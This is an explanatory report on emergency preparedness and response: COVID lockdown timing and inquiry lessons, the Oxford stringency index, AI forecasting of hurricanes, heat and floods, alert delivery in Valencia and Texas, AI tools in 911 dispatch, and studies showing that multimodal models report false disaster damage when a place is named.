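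If the count starts only at formal advice, a government with slow advisers would look decisive, as the UK might have in March. It is better to record two intervals, from evidence to advice and from advice to action, because they have different remedies. More testing might shorten the first interval, and clearer rules about who decides might shorten the second.

Neither interval measures whether the action was sufficient. Northern Ireland's politically divided executive began its autumn restrictions on 16 October, but for four weeks instead of the six its advisers had recommended.

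### What a week cost

The Inquiry says that modelling shows a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* attributes the figure to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London and puts the reduction at 48%. These figures imply roughly 48,000 modelled deaths with the actual lockdown and 25,000 with the earlier one.

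Knock and colleagues (2021) published an Imperial College London model of this type. It moves simulated people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, with separate pathways for care homes and hospitals. The researchers used it to infer when the epidemic took off in each region of England. Modellers estimate the effect of an earlier lockdown by rerunning such a simulation with transmission falling earlier.

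The result depends mainly on how fast infections were growing in the week removed. A 48% reduction from removing seven days of growth corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.4 days, by the same arithmetic as for late detection.

In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe, Alwan and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect than the Inquiry's scenario. They estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74% by 1 June and prevented about 34,000 deaths, and that acting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93%. Both percentages correspond to a doubling time of about 3.6 days. One likely reason for the larger effect is that they moved voluntary distancing forward as well as the lockdown. The Inquiry's scenario moves only the lockdown, into a week when official advice to stay apart was already slowing the virus.

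The statistician Simon Wood disputes the Imperial account more fundamentally. He wrote in *The Spectator* that infections were probably already falling before each of England's three lockdowns, and his reanalysis of Imperial's own model with Ernst Wit led to the same conclusion for the first two. If this is right, an earlier lockdown alone would have saved fewer lives. But something else must then have made infections fall, presumably the advice of 16 March and people's own caution, and starting those a week earlier would also have saved lives. The Inquiry itself says that earlier advice might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Wood's objection is therefore more about whether compulsion was needed than about whether acting earlier would have saved lives.

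However, it might have been hard to get people to be cautious earlier. An UnHerd article about a different model, from 2020, pointed out that the model assumed people would have complied just as well a week sooner, before the news from Italy frightened them. The same doubt applies to any estimate made by shifting the dates.

The date at which the count of deaths stops also matters. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not say an earlier lockdown would have lowered the death toll of the whole pandemic. Locking down earlier would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of the deaths might only have been postponed, though later infections could also have come after better treatments or a vaccine became available.

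GB News reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Their criticism of the presentation is reasonable, because the summary gives a single number with no range. The delay very likely caused thousands of deaths in the first wave, but the figure of 23,000 is much less certain.

### Dating decisions with the stringency index

Inquiries are too slow and expensive to hold in every country. For comparisons between countries, researchers often use the stringency index from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a project that recorded governments' policies day by day. The index averages nine indicators: closures of schools, workplaces and public transport, cancelled events, limits on gatherings, stay-at-home rules, limits on domestic and international travel, and public information campaigns. Each indicator *j* on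 day *t* gets a score out of 100:

*I*ⱼₜ = 100 × [*v*ⱼₜ − 0.5(*F*ⱼ − *f*ⱼₜ)] / *N*ⱼ

Stringency index = (*I*₁ₜ + *I*₂ₜ + … + *I*₉ₜ) / 9

Here *v* is the recorded level of the policy and *N* is the highest level possible. *F* is 1 if the tracker separates local from general policies for that indicator, and 0 if it doesn't. *f* is 1 if the policy applies everywhere and 0 if it applies only in some places. An indicator with no policy in force scores 0.

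Stay-at-home rules, for example, have levels from 0 to 3. Nationwide advice to stay at home is level 1 and scores 33. A nationwide order with exceptions for exercise and shopping is level 2 and scores 67. The same order in a single region scores 50, because regional rules count as half a level lower. Moving from level 1 to level 2 nationwide adds about 3.7 points to the overall index.

Researchers can use these records to count the days from a country's first confirmed death to the day it first closed its schools or passed an index of 50. This gives a rough measure of decision delay for many countries at once.

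A government's score on the index does not measure its capacity. A government may score 80 because it acted early, or because it let the virus spread until nothing milder would work. Taiwan limited the spread of the virus by tracing and quarantining people quickly and restricting international travel early, but testing and contact tracing do not count towards the index. The formula also gives local restrictions a lower score than the same restrictions nationwide, although the Inquiry considered Scotland's local measures the better decision. The tracker recorded official policies, whether or not people obeyed them.

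### Counting the lessons that someone acted on

Learning, the last step of a response, has no widely used score. One simple candidate is the share of accepted recommendations that a government has carried out by a given date. This measure can be tried on Cygnus.

The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. A committee of ministers discussed them in February 2017, but the Inquiry found no reference at the meeting to the central conclusion that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The committee never met again, and the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board it had set up to do the work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Hancock told the Inquiry that the existence of this structure had been reassuring.

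An internal UK Government table from June 2020, later disclosed through the Inquiry (UK Government, 2023), listed eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. That is a completion rate of 36% after more than three and a half years. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22, or 64%, when the pandemic arrived. The UK Government's public account, *About Exercise Cygnus*, said that actions on all 22 had been "taken forward". This is literally compatible with the internal count, since a project can be taken forward and then paused, but readers could not have told from it that 14 lessons were unfinished.

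Several officials blamed the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that the operation had also helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The Inquiry accepted that the operation had brought benefits, such as better knowledge of supply chains, but concluded that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even without it.

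The completion rate depends on how officials judged whether a lesson was complete. They marked the lesson on regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers as complete partly because the ministers were already meeting about COVID-19. They marked the lesson on surge capacity as complete after the health service wrote two unpublished briefing papers, but the Inquiry lists surge planning for health and social care as unfinished. Both could be right, because the lesson asked only for "further work" to consider the arrangements. But the strategy for using antiviral drugs stayed "ongoing" because officials keep it under review, as they should.

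Counting every lesson equally hides differences in their importance, as equal weighting does in a composite index. One of the most useful results of Exercise Cygnus was a draft pandemic influenza bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020 and presumably saved weeks of drafting. But even implementing all 22 lessons would mainly have given the UK a better plan for influenza.

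A second measure is how often the same fault turns up in the next exercise, which would make it harder for officials to judge themselves too favourably. After the first British SARS case in 2003, participants in Exercise Shipshape raised problems with contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the strategy for care homes. Most of these problems came up again in exercises up to 2016. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's definition of "complete", but it works only if organisers test the same things again and publish what they find.

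The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. It also asked them to report to their legislatures at least every three years on which recommendations they had accepted and carried out. The UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on reporting to legislatures as "closed" in its June 2025 update. This label also needs checking, because officials can close an item either when it has been delivered or when nobody intends to pursue it further.

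### Exercise Pegasus and the 2026 capabilities assessment

Healthcare Management's *Largest ever national pandemic response exercise planned* reported that the government was planning a new national pandemic exercise for autumn 2025 in response to the Inquiry. The UK Government (2026) described the exercise, called Pegasus, as the largest in the country's history in its July 2026 implementation report on the Resilience Action Plan. Pegasus had three core days and involved national and local government, businesses and voluntary organisations. Officials also used it to test a tool that estimates how many people an emergency would affect disproportionately, a subject that earlier exercises had neglected.

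The exercise's first findings informed a pandemic strategy published in March 2026, but the government planned to release the exercise report only in winter 2026. That would miss the Inquiry's three-month deadline, even counting from July 2026, when the government described the exercise as delivered. Until the report is published, outsiders have no list of lessons to measure progress against.

The National Capabilities Assessment covers more than an exercise does. In 2026 officials assessed all 23 of the government's response capabilities against the worst cases it considers reasonable to plan for. For the first time, a dedicated red team, supported by the Government Office for Science, challenged the results by looking for flaws in the assessors' reasoning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites the assessment as a precedent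 for similar planning for AI emergencies.

Red-teaming can correct an overgenerous rating, but it helps less if everyone is preparing for the wrong scenario, as the planners of Cygnus were. The government says it has since widened its pandemic planning from influenza to all five routes of transmission. It also plans to have independent panels examine its preparedness for the most serious crises, and piloted this in December 2025. A separate assessment of local partnerships has covered capabilities such as evacuation and handling floods and excess deaths, so local responders' plans can now be checked even if they aren't invited to a national exercise.

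The national assessment is internal. The implementation report mentions "systemic findings" that the government is addressing, but it doesn't list them or include ratings for any of the 23 capabilities. Without the ratings, Parliament can't check whether a capability that was weak in 2026 has improved by the next assessment.

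## AI in forecasting, detection and public warning

AI has made some forecasts of storms, heat and floods more accurate, so forecasters can give useful warnings earlier. Earlier warnings can make up for slow decisions, since a government that needs ten days to decide can still act in time if it learns of the danger eleven days ahead. The extra time helps people in danger only if officials use it well.

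### Lead time and usable time

Lead time is the time between a forecast or warning and the arrival of the hazard. Officials use up part of it deciding, the message takes time to reach people, and people need time to act. What is left is the usable time:

Usable time = lead time − time to decide − time to send the message − time to act

Suppose forecasters predict that a river will flood a town in 6 hours. Officials take 4 hours to decide on an evacuation, the alert takes half an hour to reach everyone, and leaving takes 2 hours. The usable time is 6 − 4 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.5 hours, so the last people would get out half an hour after the flood arrives. If the forecast came an hour earlier, or officials decided an hour faster, everyone would be out half an hour before the flood. The faster decision may only need a rule about who can order an evacuation at night, while the earlier forecast may take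 years of research.

Officials often wait until a forecast is more certain before they decide, so a more accurate forecast can shorten decision time as well as lengthen lead time. But if a mayor always waits until the last evening to decide, a longer lead time only makes the wait longer. The time needed to act also varies, since a care home may need six hours to do what a family with a car can do in one.

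### Hurricanes

AI's clearest gain so far is in forecasting tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). Google DeepMind trained a model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, then tested it on the cyclones of 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and wind field were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), which describes results it published in *Nature* in August. Each 15-day forecast takes less than a minute, so the company now runs 1,000 possible forecasts for each storm, and forecasters can see how many include hurricane-force winds at a given place.

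The US National Hurricane Center first used AI weather models in real-time operations in 2025. In their *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind's forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks that year were slightly more accurate than the center's own from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The center's forecasters were better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen.

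The gap in track forecasts has since grown. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared forecasts up to 6 September 2026 and found that DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. The average official five-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 nautical miles (300 km), so a 30% reduction would bring it to about 113 nautical miles. DeepMind's forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases beat both.

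The center's forecasters use DeepMind's output as guidance, so this isn't quite a contest between AI and people. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, and two people who wrote the center's report also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. That overlap matters less than it might, since anyone can recalculate the distance between a published forecast and where the storm went.

Evacuation planners need forecasts to be consistent as well as accurate. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smallest average error, but it jumped around from one run to the next while the official forecast moved steadily east. Lowry explains that human forecasters deliberately give up a little accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to order an evacuation on a forecast that may reverse six hours later. A jumpy forecast can therefore add lead time without adding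 usable time, because officials take longer to decide.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows how accurate these forecasts can be. According to NOAA, the US agency that runs the hurricane center, the official forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. DeepMind's was about as accurate or slightly better. Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reported that the storm still killed dozens of people. Four days' warning does not make houses strong enough to withstand a Category 5 hurricane. Worse forecasts might well have led to more deaths, but nobody can say how many.

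Other AI models predict storm strength less reliably. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares a general weather model from Google, built with the same technique as the cyclone model, with the leading physics-based ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Google's model predicted storm locations more accurately for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. The European Centre's own AI model underestimated them even more, so a forecaster relying on it could have predicted where a storm would land and still told people it was safe to stay. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple correction that makes that model's intensity forecasts competitive with the best in operation. Claude Fable 5, an AI model, designed and built the correction in a few hours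 under one scientist's direction.

### Weather without precedent

AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so they might be expected to fail when the weather breaks a record. An earlier 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm this. Three AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record.

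*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) attributes this more to the use of single forecasts than to AI. Engineers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared error, which leads the models to predict the average of all plausible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 37, 38, 39 or 45°C, and the local record is 40°C. The average is 39°C, so the best single forecast by this standard shows no record, whereas an ensemble can show the one-in-five chance of breaking it by five degrees.

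Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the weather of 2022. The AI ensembles beat the European physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage on heat grew with the margin by which the record was broken, but their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records and at longer lead times.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counted how many heat records in 2022 each forecast ensemble missed completely, meaning that the temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble. Depending on the lead time, the physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of them and Google's WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17%. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but made it predict records too often.

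Single forecasts are still in use, and which one is best depends on which mistakes matter more. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the AI models' errors on extremes were mostly misses, while the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. Scoring only the days when a record was broken favours the physics-based model, because this leaves out its false alarms.

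The ensemble results are good evidence against the claim that AI cannot forecast unprecedented weather, but they cover only one year. A local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. For example, the data include Seville, where temperatures that London has never had are ordinary.

### Floods

River floods are harder to forecast than heat because they depend on soil, dams and the shape of the valley as well as the weather. SAPEA warns that a system that works well in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology or fewer sensors. Google's Flood Hub nevertheless publishes river forecasts for areas in 150 countries where more than two billion people live.

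Google's researchers reported in 2024 that their model predicted extreme floods reliably. *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the evaluation with stricter rules and got much worse results. For 100-year floods, which have a 1% chance of occurring in any year, the model predicted under 6% of real floods (recall), and 1% of its flood predictions were correct (precision).

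Li and colleagues changed two of the rules Google's researchers had used. They counted a prediction as correct only if it fell on the same day as the flood, rather than within two days of it. They also defined a flood by the river's measured flow, whereas Google's researchers had used a separate threshold for the model's simulated flow.

Both changes are defensible but harsh. The timing rule counts a forecast that is one day early as both a miss and a false alarm, even though it could save lives. The other change penalizes a model that always simulates 20% too little water, but an operator can correct for that by setting the alarm 20% lower and still warn people at the right time. The timing rule alone cut the model's typical score for five-year floods by more than half, from about 0.42 to under 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to PreventionWeb, Google has since replaced the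 2024 version with an upgraded model, so these figures don't describe the forecasts people get today.

Rare floods remain hard to forecast, with or without AI. *Hapi* (2026) tested a new AI model on American rivers and found that it beat GloFAS, an established global flood forecasting system, on 200- and 500-year floods. But at 24 hours ahead, simply assuming that the river would stay as it was scored best. Most places had no more than two such floods in the test period, so a few more could easily change the ranking.

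Flash floods leave the least time to warn people, and most happen far from any river gauge. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google used Gemini to extract past floods from news reports and trained a forecasting model on them. Since March 2026, the model has forecast urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. When Zlydenko and Cohen scored official US flash flood warnings in a similar way, they estimated 22% recall and 44% precision, and they say their model does about as well in many countries without such a service. The true precision is probably higher for both, since the news doesn't report every flood. Each forecast covers a square 20 km across, which is precise enough to put rescue crews on standby but not to tell a particular street to evacuate.

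A forecast also has to reach people. IDinsight notes that few people in the Indian state of Bihar own the smartphones that receive Google's flood alerts, so a local charity pays village volunteers to pass them on. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* describes a randomised trial of these warnings across 319 local governments. The trial measures how people prepare for floods and what happens to their income, health and mortality afterwards, none of which accuracy scores measure.

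In Bangladesh, the charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to send families cash before the floods came, according to Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments*. This is an example of earlier action, but not yet evidence that the families lost less.

### Outbreaks

Software that scans news, social media and clinical records for signs of disease has been around longer than AI weather models, but the evidence that it helps is much weaker. HealthMap, an automated system run from Boston Children's Hospital, flagged a mysterious haemorrhagic fever in Guinea on 14 March 2014, nine days before the WHO announced an Ebola outbreak there. But the virus had been spreading since about December, and the early warning made little difference because the response took months. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until August.

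On 30 December 2019, HealthMap picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, later identified as COVID-19. The Canadian company BlueDot alerted its clients the next day. Both systems relied on reports that existed because doctors and officials in Wuhan had already noticed the disease. The WHO also learned of it on 31 December, so the systems were at most a day ahead of existing channels. Most governments outside Asia then waited until March to impose strict measures.

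In the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo, software that immediately spotted the first community alert on social media could have brought the official alert forward by up to three days, but it would not have shortened the week of laboratory testing that followed.

Better evidence of earlier action comes from hospitals. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh routinely sequenced bacteria from patients at one hospital to find related infections, and used machine learning to search the patients' records for a shared source. Infection-control staff, who had the authority and means to respond the same day, acted on the results. The researchers estimated that this prevented about 62 infections and five deaths in two years. Sequencing probably contributed more than the AI, and the figures depend on an estimate of how far the infections would otherwise have spread.

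National systems rarely have that advantage, and they must sort through far more noise. Suppose software reads 100,000 reports a day, of which ten describe a real new outbreak. If it catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, investigators get about 508 alerts, of which 500 are false. If better AI cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05% while still catching eight, they would get about 58 alerts, which a small team could check the same day.

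### Valencia and Texas

Officials in Spain's Valencia province had a forecast in time for the floods of 29 October 2024 but did not use it well. The national weather agency issued a red warning for extreme rain in part of the province at 7:36 am. The regional government's emergency committee met at 5 pm and sent an alert to people's phones at 8:11 pm, more than twelve and a half hours after the red warning. By then, water had swept through towns south of the city of Valencia, and many of the roughly 230 people who died in the province were already dead.

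The regional government blamed the river authority, which sent it no message about the fast-rising Poyo ravine between 4:13 and 6:43 pm. This argument has some merit, because hardly any rain fell in several of the worst-hit towns, so a rain warning gave people there little reason to expect a flood. But the investigating judge concluded in 2025, in an investigation rather than a trial, that the officials had enough information to act, that the alert was late and its content wrong, and that deaths had been avoidable. The alert told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs. Going upstairs takes a few minutes, so even a warning at 6 pm could have given people with an upper floor time to reach it.

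The National Weather Service issued a flood watch for Kerr County, Texas, on the afternoon of 3 July 2025. At 1:14 am on 4 July it issued a flash flood warning, which went automatically to mobile phones and weather radios. The service later said the warning gave more than three hours' notice. Many people were asleep or had no signal. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked the county to send its own phone alert. Some residents got it within about an hour, but others did not get it until after 10 am. More than 130 people died across Texas, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a riverside summer camp for girls.

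Four weeks later, at a hearing Texas legislators held in Kerrville, the county's emergency management coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep, and the sheriff said he first heard of the flooding at about 4:20 am. The county's top elected official had been out of town. Legislators then passed laws requiring warning sirens in flood-prone areas and better emergency plans at camps.

Better forecasts could have helped in both places. Software monitoring the Poyo gauge might have raised the alarm when nobody sent a message. In Texas, much more rain fell than the flood watch had predicted, and an accurate forecast at 9 pm would have reached people while they were still awake. But Kerr County had three hours' notice and nobody on duty to act on it, so an extra hour in the middle of the night would probably have gone unused too.

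### False alarms

Officials who hesitate to issue a warning often fear that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. Forecasters track false alarms with the false alarm ratio, which *AIFL* (2026), a study of another AI river model, defines as the share of predicted floods that do not happen. This ratio equals 1 minus the precision.

A high ratio of false alarms can be reasonable. If an evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of losses in a flood, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. At that threshold, up to 19 out of 20 evacuations could turn out to be unnecessary. This calculation requires probabilities that officials can trust, which is one reason to prefer a well-calibrated ensemble to a single forecast. It also depends on people still evacuating after repeated false alarms.

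The evidence on the effects of false alarms is mixed, and most of it concerns American tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12–29% more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with a larger share of false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although residents' estimates of the share didn't match the real figure.

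Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that the actual share of false alarms among tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the residents thought the warnings were more accurate than that. Surveys record what people say they do, so the casualty figures probably deserve more weight. But those figures don't show why more people died in areas with many false alarms, and these areas may differ in other ways, such as having weaker houses.

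Experiments can separate these causes, but they are less realistic. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide whether to salt roads against ice. Many false alarms made them trust the advice less and follow it less often, but the effect was modest. Telling them the probability of frost led to better decisions. The fear that false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings therefore has some basis, but it is a poor reason to hold back a warning when the water is already rising. AI forecasts could help by giving people a probability, or make things worse if every new system sends its own alerts to the same phones.

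### Translating alerts

About one in five people in the United States speaks a language other than English at home. The National Weather Service has used AI to translate forecasts and warnings into languages such as Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese, and said in 2023 that this had cut translation time from an hour to ten minutes. That gives people who don't read English 50 more minutes to prepare for a hurricane. But ten minutes is still too long when a tornado arrives 15 minutes after the warning, and templates that people have translated and checked in advance are safer in that case.

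A correct translation can still fail to convey how urgent an alert is. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues (2021) found that many Spanish speakers did not see the intended difference in urgency between the service's standard Spanish words for "watch" and "warning". Automated translation that used the same words would have spread the problem faster. The service also depends on its supplier. When its contract with the translation company lapsed in April 2025, automated translations stopped for several weeks during the spring tornado season.

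## AI in emergency operations and official decisions

In an emergency, dispatchers, damage assessors and commanders decide which caller gets the next ambulance, which streets to search first and how many firefighters to keep on a fire. AI now does part of this work. Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* in December that 42% of American 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating it, though those evaluating it may have done little more than watch a sales demonstration. Few of these tools have been tested in a real emergency.

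| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Main kind of test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting calls | Call audio or a nurse's notes | An alert, or the patient at highest risk | Randomised trials in working dispatch centers |
| Assessing damage | Drone or satellite images | A damage rating or a yes-or-no answer | Use after two hurricanes; benchmarks |
| Summarising | Documents about a disaster | A situation report | Comparison with human reports |
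| Querying records | A question in plain language | A figure from a database | Benchmark |
| Advising | Staffing records, weather or images | A staffing level or a place to send a team | Benchmarks and simulated decisions |

### Emergency calls

From September 2018 to December 2019, software in Copenhagen analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It transcribed the calls and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. If the probability rose above a set threshold, the software could put an alert on the dispatcher's screen. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the alert came without an explanation.

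*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerts from machine-learning software helped emergency dispatchers. The software recognised 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. The trial randomly showed or hid the software's alerts. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of flagged arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no faster with the alert.

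Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts, since only 17.8% were correct. If they had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%. A city might well accept that increase, but its emergency service should decide in advance rather than leave the choice to each dispatcher during a call.

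The trial could also easily have missed a benefit smaller than the ten-point improvement it was planned to detect. Blomberg and colleagues included only arrests that the software had flagged, which dispatchers also found easier to recognise. Dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

A newer Swedish trial was more encouraging. Dispatchers in Uppsala and Västmanland often have several low-priority patients waiting when an ambulance becomes free. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses each patient's details and the nurse's notes to mark whichever patient is at highest risk. The tool combines many small decision trees and is not a language model. In 1,245 such situations, the researchers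 checked whether the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst. It did 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. A random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time.

The evidence for this gain is borderline (*p* = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. They also stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations and measured vital signs, not survival. Still, the gain was about as large as their simulation on earlier data had suggested.

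Swedish dispatchers followed the tool's advice 80.9% of the time. The researchers estimate that dispatchers would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed it, so every 100 overrides led to about 20 fewer correct choices on balance. The tool marked its advice red when confidence was high and orange when it was low. The advice was right in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones, but dispatchers followed both about equally often. Some overrides may have been sensible for reasons that vital signs don't capture, such as severe pain.

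Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021. Two were randomised trials, apparently the only ones in the field, and they showed no consistent improvement. None of the eleven studies that developed a model tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Only two studies used a large language model as their main model. The review excluded preprints and conference papers, where much AI research appears first, so it probably missed some newer systems.

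*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system built at the software company Vstorm. When the researchers asked language models directly how urgently a patient needed care, the models recommended more urgent care than necessary in up to 50% of cases in one test set. Their system makes the model choose the guideline a nurse would use and answer its questions. This cut the rate to at most 2%, while few patients got advice that was not urgent enough. However, the test used short written notes, and frightened callers who leave things out are harder to assess.

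UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a comparison of instructions based on 12 real 911 calls. The comparison can show whose instructions were better, but not whether a panicking bystander would follow them.

Some 911 centers are starting to use AI with less urgent calls. According to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, an AI call taker in Lake County handled more than 35,000 calls within months, though that count doesn't show whether callers got the right help. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* describes a similar service due to start on 4 December 2026, with trained dispatchers still answering 911. The main hope is that dispatchers will have more time for emergencies. A center could check this by comparing how long 911 callers waited before and after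 the change.

### Buying a translator for 911

A city can also buy an AI tool without any evidence that it works. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) examines a service in Ohio that translates text messages to 911 and advertises 55 languages. The supplier used Microsoft's translation service and gave the 911 center no evaluation data. Its representative said the aim was to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether that happened.

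Two of the researchers visited the center in September 2025 with an Arabic-speaking colleague and a Nepali-speaking colleague, who both had trouble using the system. It was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters, and the Nepali-speaking colleague didn't know how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

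Dispatchers usually can't spot a bad translation because they don't know the language. The people texting can't either, because the system doesn't notify them that it is translating or show them the result. The city already provided human interpreters for voice calls, so the new service should be compared with interpreted calls. Press coverage suggested that people could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters", but the center prefers voice calls whenever a caller can safely speak.

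The visit was a small, informal test, so it can't show how often translations fail. But two native speakers found basic problems in one visit, and the city could have asked for such a test before signing the contract. Ohio has a detailed policy on buying AI for state agencies, but the city had no equivalent. A city could make payment depend on tests that use messages from local residents, and require the supplier to repeat the tests after each update.

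### Damage seen from the air

After a disaster, responders use drone and satellite images to find damaged buildings. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes the first known operational use of AI to rate building damage from drone images. The system rated 222 buildings in Florida after Hurricane Debby and 193 after Hurricane Helene. When the map data didn't line up with the images, performance fell by at least 39.1%. Staff had to correct the alignment by hand, which used up some of the time the system was meant to save.

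That system was built only to assess damage. General-purpose models that accept both images and text are easier to use, since a responder can ask whether a picture shows damage. Their answers also draw on what they have learned about the place. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such models on 240 pairs of images from 43 disasters. In each pair, one image showed an area before the disaster, with every building intact, and the other showed damage in the same area.

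The researchers asked models whether each image showed buildings damaged or destroyed by a disaster, and varied only the sentence before the question. That sentence named the place in the image, named another place, or was left out, and it never mentioned a disaster. In one example, a model correctly reported no damage in an image of the port of Beirut taken before the 2020 explosion, but reported damage when the request named the port.

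The table gives the average rates. The control places had no well-known disasters. The last column shows how many damage reports would be correct if one image in ten showed real damage.

| Place named in the request | False alarms on intact images | Real damage detected | Damage reports that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% | 51% |
| The place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% | 39% |
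| A control place | 2.5% | 54.5% | 71% |

If an agency checked 1,000 images, 100 of which showed real damage, naming the place would produce about 4 more correct reports and 47 more false ones. Naming a control place would prevent most false alarms, but the models would miss nearly half the damage. This is worrying for towns without a famous past disaster, because their names may have the same effect.

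More information made the problem worse. In a test on intact areas photographed after a disaster, naming the place raised the false-alarm rate by 5.6 percentage points. When the models also had images from before the disaster, as analysts normally do, the increase was 16.9 points. In the main test, adding the date of the disaster to the place name raised the false-alarm rate to 21.6%.

The likely cause is information about past disasters that the models learned in training. When a request included the place and date of a disaster, the models reported damage in 9.2% of plain grey images, compared with 0.8% when it did not. The effect disappeared when open-weight models, whose parameters are public, were asked about recent disasters they did not recognise.

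Chen and colleagues also had the models choose whether to send a single search-and-rescue team to an intact site or a damaged one. They gave one site the disaster's place name and the other a control name, then swapped the names. The models chose the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster's place name. In a real disaster, this mistake could leave people under rubble while rescuers searched an undamaged street.

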